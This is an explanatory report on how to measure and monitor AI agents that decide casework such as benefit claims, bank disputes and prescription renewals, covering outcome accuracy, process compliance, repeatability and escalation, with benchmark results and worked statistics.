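# Measuring and monitoring AI agents that handle casework

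## What casework is and what an AI agent does in it

Casework involves establishing the facts of one person's situation, applying rules to those facts and dealing with that person. Examples include benefit claims, disputed bank payments, complaints and personnel matters. Banks, councils and health companies now give parts of this work to AI systems, and they need a way to tell whether it is done well.

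A case is one person's matter, from first contact or filing to closure, together with its record. The person is the client, whatever the institution calls them (claimant, customer, patient, employee), and a caseworker is a human employee who decides or handles cases. The file is often incomplete, so someone has to establish the facts. For example, a payslip may cover four weeks when the rule is based on a calendar month, or two documents may give different addresses. The rules, which range from statutes to the office manual, leave some questions to discretion. Two sensible caseworkers may disagree, for instance, about whether a client had a good reason for reporting a change late. The decision has consequences for the client, such as a higher or lower payment, a refund or no refund, a renewed prescription, or a doctor's appointment.

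Answering questions is different from casework, even when the questions are about cases. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about English councils, separates the two. Its *Introducing the new virtual assistant* says that the online assistant explains how to complain and what the Ombudsman can look at, while staff make every decision on a complaint. Employees of the US Social Security Administration put policy questions to an internal chatbot, which returns links to the underlying documents, MeriTalk reported in June 2026. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has sought bids for a system that works out why someone is calling and routes the call, according to TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims*. A reviewer can check an answer against its source text. To check a decision, the reviewer needs both the rules and the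 facts of the case, and usually nobody but the decider has worked out what the right result is.

An agent is an AI system built on a language model that converses, reads and changes records through software tools, and takes steps on its own. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which describes the agents at the digital bank Nubank, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a developer sets the sequence of steps in advance, and a language model at most carries out some of them. In an agent, the model chooses the next step itself. It reasons about the information it has, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again, until it finishes, fails or needs something more from the client. This difference matters for measurement because an agent may disclose a balance before checking identity in one case out of a hundred, with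 no change in its software, while a workflow will do so only if somebody programmed it that way.

### One case, step by step

In a hypothetical benefits office, 10,000 clients report a change in income each month, and an AI agent handles the reports. It passes 1,500 to caseworkers and closes the other 8,500 itself. In 340 of the cases it closes (4%), it sets a payment that the rules and the facts do not support. The office does not know about these errors because a closed case with a wrong payment looks like any other closed case. Clients who get too much have little reason to call, and clients who get too little may assume that the amount is right.

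One of the 10,000 is a woman whose employer has cut her hours. The agent must first establish that the person writing is the client. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a set of 100 simulated conversations with a fictional bank's card agent, has a typical rule for this. The caller must give the last four digits of a card, then a name, and then either the address or the phone number on file before the agent shares or changes anything.

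She uploads two payslips, and the agent reads off the employer, the period and the pay. Worcestershire County Council in England uses an agent for this step in bus pass applications. It flags wrong photographs, dates of birth and proofs of address. *AI helps Worcestershire CC process 2,500 bus pass applications* (Lepone, 2026) reports that the agent checked nearly 7,500 documents in almost 2,500 applications in its first eight months.

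An agent uses tool calls to invoke functions of the institution's software. Some tools only read records, while others change them. Nubank's card-delivery agent has one tool that fetches the customer's profile, one that looks up where the card is, and one that issues a new card. Since a language model may repeat a call when the result is unclear, the bank builds the tools that change records so that a second identical call has no further effect. Otherwise the customer might get two cards. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, gives its agents an operating policy alongside the tools, because an operation may be technically available and still wrong under the policy. For example, the benefits agent can call the function that changes a payment at any time, but the rules allow it to do so only once it has the evidence.

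The agent then decides the case. It may apply the right rule to a wrong fact. For example, if it treats four weeks' pay as a month's pay, it understates her monthly income by about 8%. It may also choose a rule that does not apply to her, even when it has the facts right.

The agent must then tell the client its decision and anything else the rules require. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 120 simulated customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including government benefits, shows how easily an agent can miss this step. In one example, a customer orally disputes an unauthorised payment. If a US bank wants written confirmation of an oral dispute, it must say so when it receives the dispute and give the address to send it to. Two agents file the same dispute and leave identical records, but only one gives the customer this information.

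Finally, the case closes or goes to a person. In escalation, the agent passes a case, or a decision in it, to a human with authority to decide. The company Doctronic runs an agent in Utah that renews prescriptions. Its steps, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes them, follow much the same order as those in the benefits office. The agent confirms the patient's identity, asks about prescriptions and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database. It then either renews the prescription or transfers the patient to a doctor.

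The agent's work on a case leaves a trace, a time-ordered record of its messages, tool calls, tool results and actions. In the bank dispute, a reviewer can find the missing notice only in the trace. The software around the agents in *CXBench* writes the trace in a form that allows additions but not deletions. Nubank logs the inputs, outputs, delays and errors of every tool call, with sensitive fields masked. A complete trace shows that the agent read a payslip, but not that the payslip was forged or that the client misunderstood the letter.

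### Three arrangements

Institutions differ a good deal in how much of this work an agent does without a person and in how an error reaches the client.

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent drafts and a caseworker decides. Nava Labs, which builds software for public benefits, has released tools that read documents and fill in benefit applications for a caseworker to validate, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Nava Labs Releases Open-Source AI Toolkit to Support Public Benefits Caseworkers*. The US nonprofit Code for America (2026) is building tools with the AI company Anthropic for caseworkers in SNAP, the federal food benefit. The tools start with answering policy questions, and the partners plan to add document review and drafting letters to clients. In this arrangement, a wrong draft does harm only if the caseworker accepts it, so any measurement reflects the caseworker and the tool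 together. ExecutiveBiz reports that in an evaluation with 125 caseworkers, the Nava chatbot improved the accuracy of decisions by about 40 percent. That could mean a relative increase, such as from 50% correct to 70%, or an increase of 40 percentage points. Neither would show how accurate the chatbot would be without caseworkers.

Under supervision, the agent works the case through to a result, and a person checks every result before it takes effect or soon afterwards. Worcestershire has human oversight before the final decision on a bus pass. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a first phase for Doctronic's agent in which a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. That was still the rule seven months into the pilot, though one of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription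 refill pilot program in Utah*, that "the AI is still doing all the work". Unlike a caseworker who gets a draft and still has to decide the case, a supervisor gets a finished piece of work and has to find what is wrong with it.

An agent closes cases alone when its decisions take effect without anyone looking at the individual case, except for cases that it escalates or that are sampled for review. Nubank's card-delivery agent can reissue a card with no human involved. It hands the case to a person when a request falls outside its routines, it cannot get the data, or its confidence in an answer is low. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of customers who resolved their problem without a human was 29 percentage points higher than with earlier versions. The stakes in a lost card are modest, and the bank does not let its agents make unconstrained or irrevocable decisions about credit,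 debt or limits. *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that machines now handle "auto-adjudication" at the Kansas labor department, while staff take the cases that need judgment. This system may not be an agent, since the description would equally fit a conventional program that applies fixed rules.

The same agent can move from one arrangement to another. Nolla Health began offering AI-written acne prescriptions in Utah on October 5, 2026, with physician review that decreases in stages, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. The agent sends the next 400 patients' prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% once a month, and most patients' prescriptions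 will get no review. Another new Utah pilot, August AI's for refills, also moves from review before release to review afterwards, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

Until recently, most agents worked with frequent human involvement. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use and found that 68% of the systems ran at most ten steps before a human intervened. The survey covers agents of every kind, over-represents the researchers' professional networks and dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence about casework today. The agent in the invented benefits office works more independently than most of those systems, closing 85% of cases without a person.

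### The terms of measurement

A reference decision is the answer, usually set by expert reviewers, used to score an agent's decision. At Nubank, three analysts label each conversation in a test set, and the majority label becomes the reference. The choice of reference can change the measured error rate, as Doctronic's early results show. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician reviewed the case. Counting approval by either physician raises the agreement rate to 97%. The agent's error rate on recommended renewals is therefore 9% or 3%, depending on the reference. Because the second physician saw only cases the first had not approved, the second review could raise the agent's score but not lower it.

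Precision and recall describe how well a search finds what it is looking for. Suppose the benefits office runs a program over its closed cases to look for likely errors, and 340 of those cases are wrong. The program flags 500 cases, and caseworkers who rework them find that 200 are wrong. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are wrong, here 200 out of 500, or 40%. Recall is the share of all wrong cases that the program flagged, here 200 out of 340, or about 59%. The office can calculate precision from the reworked cases, but not recall, because it does not know how many wrong cases the program missed. Published figures often have the same gap. Worcestershire's agent detected hundreds of problems in applications, but nobody can calculate its recall without a count of the problems it missed.

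An office that cannot rework 8,500 cases can draw some at random. Say it draws 400 and finds 16 wrong, which is 4%. Another draw might have turned up 11 or 22. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate, and for a share *p* found in *n* random cases the usual approximation to the 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 16 errors in 400, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to about 6%, or roughly 170 to 510 wrong decisions a month. The "95%" means that if the office drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for random variation between samples. If the reviewers miss half the errors, the interval will be based on an estimate that tends to be about half the true rate.

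That is one reason for having two people rate the same cases. Simple agreement flatters them when errors are rare. Let two reviewers each rate 1,000 cases and each call 40 of them wrong. If they picked those 40 blindly, they would still agree on about 92% of the cases, since nearly everything gets the label "right". Cohen's kappa takes out this chance agreement:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the agreement observed and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If the two reviewers in fact agree on 95% of the cases, kappa is only about 0.35. Gupta and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as a sign that the labels are well defined. They apply the same measure to LLM judges, language models that grade the work of an agent. On one test, two such judges had a kappa of exactly zero because one of them had given every conversation the same label. High agreement is still no proof of correctness,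 as two reviewers who learned the job from the same mistaken manual will agree very well.

### Evaluation, monitoring and audit

Different people in an institution can use these measures at different times. Evaluation tests an agent on prepared cases with known reference decisions, before release or before a new version replaces the old one. Monitoring tracks the agent's live work, and NIST, the US standards agency, divides it further into categories. Brian Peltier, the Social Security Administration's chief AI officer, asked for both in remarks reported by MeriTalk. He wanted constant testing from the beginning, because an agent "can do things that you may not expect", and sampling in production. The benefits office evaluates its agent by scoring it on last year's test cases, and monitors it by reviewing fifty cases each week that closed on Friday.

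An audit is an examination of work against stated criteria by someone who is not responsible for that work. In some fields, the law requires the records that an audit depends on. Doctronic's 91% and 97% are monitoring figures, not audit results, because the physicians who produced them work for the company. Utah's AI office has since begun an independent review. The state's medical licensing board, which had protested that nobody consulted it about Doctronic, will choose the physician who oversees the prescription reviews in the Nolla pilot.

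## Measuring whether a case was decided correctly and by the right procedure

Outcome accuracy is the share of cases that end in the result the rules and facts require. To calculate it, an office needs a reference decision for each case and a definition of what counts as one result. That definition alone can change the score by more than nine percentage points.

### What to count

Suppose experienced caseworkers rework 200 of the income reports that the benefits office's agent closed alone. Each case involves three issues: how much the client now earns, who lives in the household, and when the change takes effect. The agent fills in 20 data fields per case, and the correct payments for the 200 clients total £100,000 a month.

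The reviewers find eight cases with a wrong payment. Five clients get too little and three get too much, by totals of £300 and £600 respectively. These eight cases contain ten wrongly decided issues and 14 wrong fields. In 12 other cases the payment is right but one field is wrong, such as an employer's name written in a way that the payroll system does not recognise.

| Unit counted | Total | Wrong | Accuracy |
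|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record, with every field correct | 200 | 20 | 90.0% |
| Case, with the payment correct | 200 | 8 | 96.0% |
| Issue | 600 | 10 | 98.3% |
| Data field | 4,000 | 26 | 99.4% |
| Money, all errors added up | £100,000 | £900 | 99.1% |
| Money, overpayments minus underpayments | £100,000 | £300 | 99.7% |

Every row describes the same work. The field score looks nearly perfect because it counts 20 fields per case, and most fields are right even in a case with an error. If errors were independent, 99.35% accuracy per field would leave 0.9935²⁰, or about 88%, of cases free of error. The actual figure is 90% because a few cases contain several errors. The last row is the most misleading about how clients fared, because the £600 overpaid to three people cancels out the £300 underpaid to five others.

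The number of cases with a correct payment is the measure closest to what clients care about. Issue and field scores are more useful for fixing the agent, since they show whether it makes mistakes on earnings or on dates. *T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, reports separate scores for individual tool calls, the values supplied to them, and the whole conversation. A conversation passes only if the agent made every expected call with every expected value and got identical results.

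Strict matching of this kind can mark correct decisions as failures. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) tested agents on simulated business tasks by comparing the final records with a single correct set, and notes that a correct decision fails if it is recorded with nonstandard field values. Checking only the payment can pass a case that was handled wrongly, since an agent may set the right amount but also overwrite the client's address. The benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* therefore checks for side effects as well as the intended change.

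### Errors against the client and errors in the client's favour

Two agents can have the same outcome accuracy and cause very different harm. Suppose each agent decides the same 1,000 claims, of which 800 are from eligible people. Agent A denies 40 eligible claims and grants no ineligible ones. Agent B denies 10 eligible claims and grants 30 ineligible ones. Both are right in 96% of cases, but A denies 5% of eligible claims, compared with 1.25% for B, while B grants 15% of ineligible claims. An office that reviewed only grants would find no errors in A's work.

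Underpayments and overpayments need the same separation. An office can then combine the counts in a weighted total,

harm = *w*₁ × wrongful denials + *w*₂ × wrongful grants,

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ express how bad it considers each kind of error. If a wrongful denial counts five times as much as a wrongful grant, A's total is 200 and B's is 80. If a wrongful grant counts three times as much as a wrongful denial, A's total is 40 and B's is 100. No amount of data will settle the weights, because they depend on judgments about how long an error will last, whether anyone is likely to correct it and how well the client can bear it. An overpayment may also hurt the client if the office later demands the money back. Anyone who publishes a weighted total should therefore publish the separate counts and the weights with it.

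### Process compliance and the false pass

Process compliance means that the agent took the required steps in the required order, whatever the result. An agent can follow the procedure and still reach a wrong result, for example if it confirms the client's identity, opens both payslips and applies the right rule but misreads a smudged figure. A false pass is a right result reached by a procedure that broke a requirement, such as when the agent sets the correct payment before checking who is writing.

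Researchers have known since the early benchmarks of customer-service agents that an agent can reach the right outcome by the wrong procedure. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) simulated conversations with retail and airline customers. They scored an agent by comparing the final database with the one correct result, and by searching its messages for the information the customer needed. They acknowledged that a passing run could still break policy, for instance if the agent processed a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

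A reviewer looking for such breaches in the trace needs to check more than the steps where the agent changes a record. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) point out in *POLICYGUIDE* that telecoms troubleshooting runs through diagnosis, instruction and verification, and that the agent may complete all of these steps without changing a record. By their analysis, requirements to do things in a set order make up 54% of the telecoms policy in a successor to *τ-bench*, but less than 5% of its airline and retail policies.

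The agent's statements also need checking against what it read and did. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) checks whether the agent's actions obeyed the policy, whether its statements about the policy were true, whether it had done what it claimed, and whether it reported data as the tools returned them. It also checks whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions, so the paper's category is somewhat wider than the false pass.

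On *τ-bench*, between 27% and 78% of the successes of three models failed at least one of the six checks. Without those successes, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%. Mistral-Large-3 fell from 68% to 16%, which put it behind Kimi-K2-Thinking, which fell from 61% to 27%. An LLM judge did the grading. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and agreed with 94% to 95% of the rejections (the judge's precision). Its recall, the share of faulty successes that it caught, is unknown.

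### CXBench

In *CXBench*, published in October 2026, Yu and colleagues linked procedural requirements to cited regulations. They extracted 55 obligations from US regulatory texts and, after removing duplicates, wrote 53 rule cards. Each card gives the obligation's source, when it applies, the behaviour it requires, the evidence to look for in the trace, and the test. The card for the oral bank dispute described earlier cites Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments, and its test is whether the agent gave the notice about written confirmation before asking the customer to approve the draft dispute.

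The benchmark has 20 tasks in each of six fields. A language model plays the customer and has private facts that the agent must ask for. The agent reads records, makes checks and prepares a draft, which the surrounding software submits once the customer has confirmed its details. One program then checks the final records. For the process score, another program checks the order of events, permissions and whether the filing matches what the customer confirmed. An LLM judge checks the requirements that depend on meaning, using a checklist. Failing any item, even a minor one, fails the whole process check.

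Yu and colleagues ran seven models once on each of the 120 tasks, for a total of 840 runs. The outcome was right in 582 runs (69.3%). Of those, 116 (13.8% of all runs) passed both checks, and the other 466 were false passes. This means four out of five runs with the right outcome had broken at least one requirement.

| Field | Right outcome | Right outcome and process | False pass |
|---|---|---|---|
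| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% | 88.6% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% | 80.0% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% | 62.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Telecommunications | 67.1% | 26.4% | 40.7% |
| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% | 11.4% |

In government benefits, the agents got the right outcome in 118 of 140 runs but also followed the procedure in only six of those. A field's rank by outcome doesn't predict its rank by compliance, and the same is true of models. Glm-5.1 and deepseek-v4-flash tied for the best outcome rate at 77.5%, but glm-5.1 passed both checks in 21.7% of runs and deepseek-v4-flash in 13.3%. Gpt-5.4 had a lower outcome rate, 64.2%, yet passed both checks in 20.8% of runs. Some of these differences in rank may be due to chance. With 120 tasks per model, the confidence interval for glm-5.1's rate of passing both checks runs from 15% to 30%, and only six of the 21 comparisons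 between pairs of models were statistically significant.

Of the 466 false passes, 329 failed on the judge's verdict alone, so the results depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. Yu and colleagues compared the judge with a human expert on 120 traces from one of the agents, and the two agreed on 106 (88%). The expert agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 fail verdicts but only 23 of its 33 pass verdicts. The judge was therefore slightly too lenient on these traces, so excessive strictness probably doesn't explain the low scores. However, the team had used the same traces to refine the judge, and it may be less accurate on new ones. An office that knows how often its judge errs can correct the rate it measures. A different judge, gpt-6-astra, gave a similar overall rate on 720 of the runs (14.7% instead of 13.9%), although it raised glm-5.1's rate from 21.7% to 28.3%.

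The score also depends on which requirements the graders include. In a variant of the test where gpt-5.4 could submit filings itself, its rate of passing both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Almost all of that drop came from checks that penalised the agent for submitting filings itself. Without those checks, the rate was 18.3%, statistically indistinguishable from the original. Likewise, in 47 of the false passes, insurance agents broke a rule that required them to read a policy summary before checking whether the caller had authority to report the claim. That order comes from an institution's workflow, not from the regulations.

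The 13.8% should not be taken as how often agents obey the law in real offices. The customers and their records were simulated. The researchers interpreted the regulations themselves, and the experts who reviewed the rule cards and the judge's instructions were software engineers, though industry partners also looked at the rules. The agents received policy instructions but not the full grading specification. No human staff attempted the tasks, so nobody knows how a trained caseworker would score under a standard that fails a case for one minor slip. The evidence is much stronger for the narrower conclusion that final records show very little about compliance. Even if the judge was wrong about a tenth of the runs it failed despite a right outcome, more than two-thirds of all runs with a right outcome would still have broken a requirement.

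### Does procedure matter if the result is right?

A manager might say that all this is beside the point if clients get the right payment. The argument has three premises:

- Casework exists to give people what the rules and the facts entitle them to.
- Procedure is valuable only as a means to that end.
- An office can tell whether a result is right without looking at the procedure.

If all three are true, a missed step in a correctly decided case is harmless, and there is no reason to measure it.

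An office that tests an agent on cases with reference decisions can recognise a right result without looking at the procedure. It usually cannot do this with live cases, so the steps the agent took are much of the evidence that its decisions are right. If the agent set a payment without opening the payslips, a correct figure was luck, and the next client's may be wrong. A manager could reply that a skipped step then matters only as a warning sign, and only if skipped steps do predict wrong results. It is fair to ask for evidence that they do, but *CXBench* cannot provide it. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results don't show whether a model that skipped a step and still reached the right result would get it wrong on another attempt.

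The idea that procedure is only a means to the right result is harder to defend. An identity check protects clients from strangers who ask about their affairs. If the person writing is the client, an agent that skipped the check has disclosed nothing to the wrong person, but it would have given a thief the same information. The bank customer who is never told about written confirmation has a correctly filed dispute but does not know that the bank is waiting for a letter. The manager could keep the argument by counting the notice as part of the result, but could then no longer measure outcomes from the final records alone.

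Casework also involves more than giving people what they are entitled to. Someone whose claim is refused without anyone reading the file has a legitimate grievance, even if reading it would have led to the same refusal. So does a client who had to provide three more proofs than her neighbour to get the same payment. Cao and colleagues list such uneven demands for verification among the risks that outcome scores leave out.

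The manager's objection does hold for some requirements, though. If an insurance agent reads the policy summary and checks the caller's authority before it files anything, doing those two steps in the reverse order seems unlikely to harm anyone. Cao and colleagues concede that their scoring treats all violations as equally disqualifying, and they suggest weighting them by operational risk. An office could also record whom each requirement protects. It could then report a disclosure to an unverified caller separately from a breach of internal housekeeping, instead of combining them in one compliance rate.

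### Policies with more than one defensible answer

The rules and facts of a case do not always determine what the agent should have done, though measures of outcome accuracy and process compliance both assume they do. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines places where a policy is silent, ambiguous or contradictory, so that a competent agent could justify more than one action. It calls these loopholes and distinguishes them from mistakes in the reference decisions, where the answer marked as correct contradicts the policy on any reading.

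Cao audited the airline and retail policies of *τ²-bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*, in two stages. He first went through the clauses without looking at any results. For each clause he asked whether it covered the situation, dealt with edge cases, combined clearly with other clauses and relied on anything unstated. He then turned to the tasks that agents had failed, and checked whether the agent had relied on a doubtful clause and whether a competent human could have defended the same decision. He found 15 loopholes in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. They take five forms:

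- The policy does not mention the situation at all.
- A clause covers the topic but omits an edge case.
- Two clauses that are clear by themselves give conflicting instructions.
- A rule depends on a concept that the policy never defines.
- The policy does not say whether a customer may use two permitted steps one after the other.

Under the airline policy, for example, a customer with a basic economy ticket cannot change flights but can upgrade the cabin. The policy does not specify whether the customer can upgrade first and then change flights. Another clause provides for compensation after the agent has confirmed the facts and changed or cancelled the booking. Agents usually treated the change or cancellation as a condition and withheld compensation. The reference decisions were based on the more generous reading, and agents succeeded in one of 24 attempts at the two tasks concerned.

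Loopholes affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of its attempts at those seven and 65% at the rest, while the success rates of two weaker models were only about five percentage points lower on the seven. Cao argues that if these tasks were simply harder, the strongest model's success rate should have dropped the least. This is suggestive, but it rests on three models with 28 attempts each at the affected tasks, and on one researcher's view of what is defensible.

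The gaps in the policy text affected no retail tasks, because the retail software blocks any second change to an order. The airline software, according to its policy, does not check eligibility for cancellation or compensation. Casework is usually closer to the airline tasks. A benefits office can program its system to reject a payment above the legal maximum, but it would struggle to program a test for whether a client had a good reason for reporting a change late.

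Cao recommends that evaluators accept several answers where the policy leaves the question open, report scores with and without the affected tasks, and clarify the policy itself. The next version's maintainers rewrote individual tasks but did not clarify the policy. In two tasks that depend on the same clause about upgrades, they set the correct answer to allow the manoeuvre in one and refuse it in the other.

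In casework, accepting several answers as correct can hide unequal treatment. Suppose the agent accepts a hospital stay as a good reason for one client's late report and rejects it for another's. A reviewer who looks at each decision alone may find both defensible. Until the office decides how to interpret the rule, it should at least check that its agent interprets it the same way each time.

### Repeatability

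A language model may act differently when it receives the same case twice. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") to measure this. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. It suits a programmer who can test several versions of some code and keep the one that works, but it suits casework less well because a client gets only one decision.

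To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. With three successes in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. It is tempting to square the success rate of 75% instead, which gives 56%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

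If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every case and its attempts are independent, its probability of getting the same case right eight times in a row (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. An agent that always gets nine cases out of ten right and always gets the tenth wrong also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%, because repeating a case never changes the result. The same average is therefore compatible with a pass^8 anywhere from about 43% to 90%, depending on how the failures are spread across cases, so Milletarì and Kundu calculate the measure for each task before averaging.

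Attempts at the same task may also not be independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) mentions a common prompt template and cache state among the conditions that repeated runs can share. If a database is down during one test session, all eight attempts may fail together, and if a template suits the task, all eight may succeed. Multiplying probabilities then makes the agent look less repeatable than it was in that test. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports systematic violations of the independence assumption in its experiments. A tester can reduce this dependence by spreading the attempts over different days and conditions.

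Extra attempts are no substitute for extra cases. With *m* tasks and *n* attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

*v*/*m* + *q*/(*nm*),

where *v* is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and *q* is the average variance of a single attempt within a task. More attempts shrink only the term with *q*. In an example that Milletarì and Kundu work through, with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error of the average is 7.3 percentage points. Someone who treated the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would get 2.5 points and be far too confident.

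Agents have improved since 2024, when GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* on one attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. When Kang and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 on *τ²-bench*, it solved 80% of retail tasks on one attempt and 60% on all four attempts, compared with 64% and 46% for airline tasks and 38% and 19% for telecoms. If attempts were independent and every task within a domain had the same chance of being solved, the four-attempt rates would have been only 41%, 17% and 2%. The actual rates were higher probably mostly because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Kang and colleagues then added a second model that followed the policy as a flow chart and flagged any missing step to the agent. This raised the four-attempt rate from 19% to 61% in telecoms, but only from 60% to 61% in retail.

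Two agents with similar accuracy may differ in how consistently they succeed. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which covers in-car assistants, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 have average success rates of 68% and 67% on a single attempt, but 53% and 58% when they must succeed on all three attempts.

A list of tool calls would miss part of the variation. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models repeatedly on 19 tasks. The models mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with an average consistency score of 0.87 out of 1, but the values they supplied to those tools were less consistent, at 0.69. In the benefits office, this would be like an agent that always calls the function for changing a payment but does not always enter the same income.

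An agent can have a low pass^k because it is erratic or because it makes the same mistake every time, which gives a score of zero. A corrected instruction may be enough to fix a consistent mistake, but an erratic agent may need a check on every case. To distinguish the two, an office should record how often repeated attempts agree, whether or not they are right.

The definition of success in pass^k can also include following the right procedure. Cao and colleagues calculated pass^k over four attempts, first with the benchmark's own scoring and then with their six checks added. On retail tasks, adding the checks lowered GPT-5's score from 58% to 24%, Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 31% to 4%, and Mistral-Large-3's from 46% to 3%.

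## When a case should go to a human, and whether the handover worked

Outcome accuracy, process compliance and repeatability describe how well an agent handles the cases it keeps, but it should pass some cases to a human. The agent in the benefits office passes 1,500 of its 10,000 monthly cases to caseworkers. The office has to find out whether those were the right cases to pass on and whether the caseworkers received them in a form they could use.

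### Escalating, asking, abstaining and refusing

Escalation is only one option when an agent should not decide a case yet. Suppose the woman whose employer cut her hours uploads one payslip when the rule requires two. The agent should ask her for the other, since a caseworker would have to ask her as well. If she wants it to record less income than the payslips show, it should refuse. If she asks how the change affects a tax matter that another office handles, it may abstain, which means telling her it cannot answer and going no further. But if her payslips contradict the figures her employer sent, and she insists the employer is wrong, the agent should escalate, which makes a caseworker responsible for the case, because someone with authority has to choose which to believe.

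An office can count these actions separately only if its records distinguish them. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft from the company Brightbeam AI, proposes a format for recording work that people and agents share. The format records abstention and escalation as events of their own, distinct from silence, a timeout or a failure. Without that distinction, a case that reached a caseworker because a database was down looks like one the agent escalated on purpose.

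Tests should also distinguish escalating a case from other ways of not answering it, such as asking for clarification. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models, with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters, on 400 synthetic healthcare episodes in which the model had to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate. In the episodes that called for escalation, Llama-3.2-3B asked for clarification 70% of the time and escalated 10% of the time. A test that checked only whether the model had held back from answering would have passed it in at least 80% of these episodes. Qwen3-1.7B answered in 91% of them.

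Asking too often is also a fault. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which withholds information that agents need and measures whether they notice, treats asking too many questions as just as serious a fault as asking too few. Using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand.

### Mandatory and discretionary triggers

A trigger is a condition that should make the agent escalate. Some triggers are mandatory:

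- A law reserves the decision for an official.
- The decision exceeds the agent's authority, such as a payment change above a set amount.
- Someone is in danger, for instance when a client writes that she has run out of insulin and cannot pay for more.
- The client asks for a human.

The agent's confidence has no bearing on limits of authority. A 99% chance of setting the right payment does not give the agent permission to set it. These limits can also apply to people. In an example from Shahid and colleagues, an agent proposes a refund credit above its limit and requests a review. The reviewer changes the amount, the new figure exceeds a second limit, and the case goes to another reviewer.

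When a trigger is discretionary, such as uncertainty or conflicting evidence, the agent has to weigh the risk of acting against the time a person would spend on the case. For Nubank's card agent, handover is mandatory when a request falls outside its routines and discretionary when its confidence is low.

Even a precisely worded escalation rule can be hard to apply. For *SCOPE* (2026), Mazza and Levi, who work for the AI company Plurai, built a set of 371 customer-support dialogues around one rule. The agent should escalate once the customer has raised the same unresolved request three times, even in different words, and a message that adds a new question or fact does not count. Language models judged whether the agent's last reply had escalated exactly when the rule required it. With the rule in its prompt, gpt-5.4-nano judged correctly 56% of the time, while gpt-5.5 did so 89% of the time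 at a high reasoning setting. Splitting the rule into narrow questions and combining the answers with ordinary code raised gpt-5.4-nano's accuracy to 82%.

Keyword rules cost less to run but fail more easily when the wording changes. The models Zheng and colleagues tested missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations, even with a prompt that warned them to look for danger signs and contradictions. The researchers then added a program that searched the text for such signs and could override the model, which cut the missed share to between 12% and 24%. When they reworded 30 of the trigger phrases to avoid the program's patterns, it recognised none of them. It also produced false alarms, such as when a pattern meant to catch a numb arm matched letters inside "pharmacy, lot number".

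The benchmark is also limited because one author set the reference actions without any clinician, and the 320 test episodes come from only 32 scenarios. The models are far weaker than those an institution would probably choose today, so the miss rates are weak evidence about current agents. The contrast between clean and contradictory episodes is more informative. The strongest model chose an acceptable action in 97% of clean episodes but only 78% of those with conflicting information, so an agent tested only on clean cases may look better at escalation than it is.

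### A cost rule for discretionary cases

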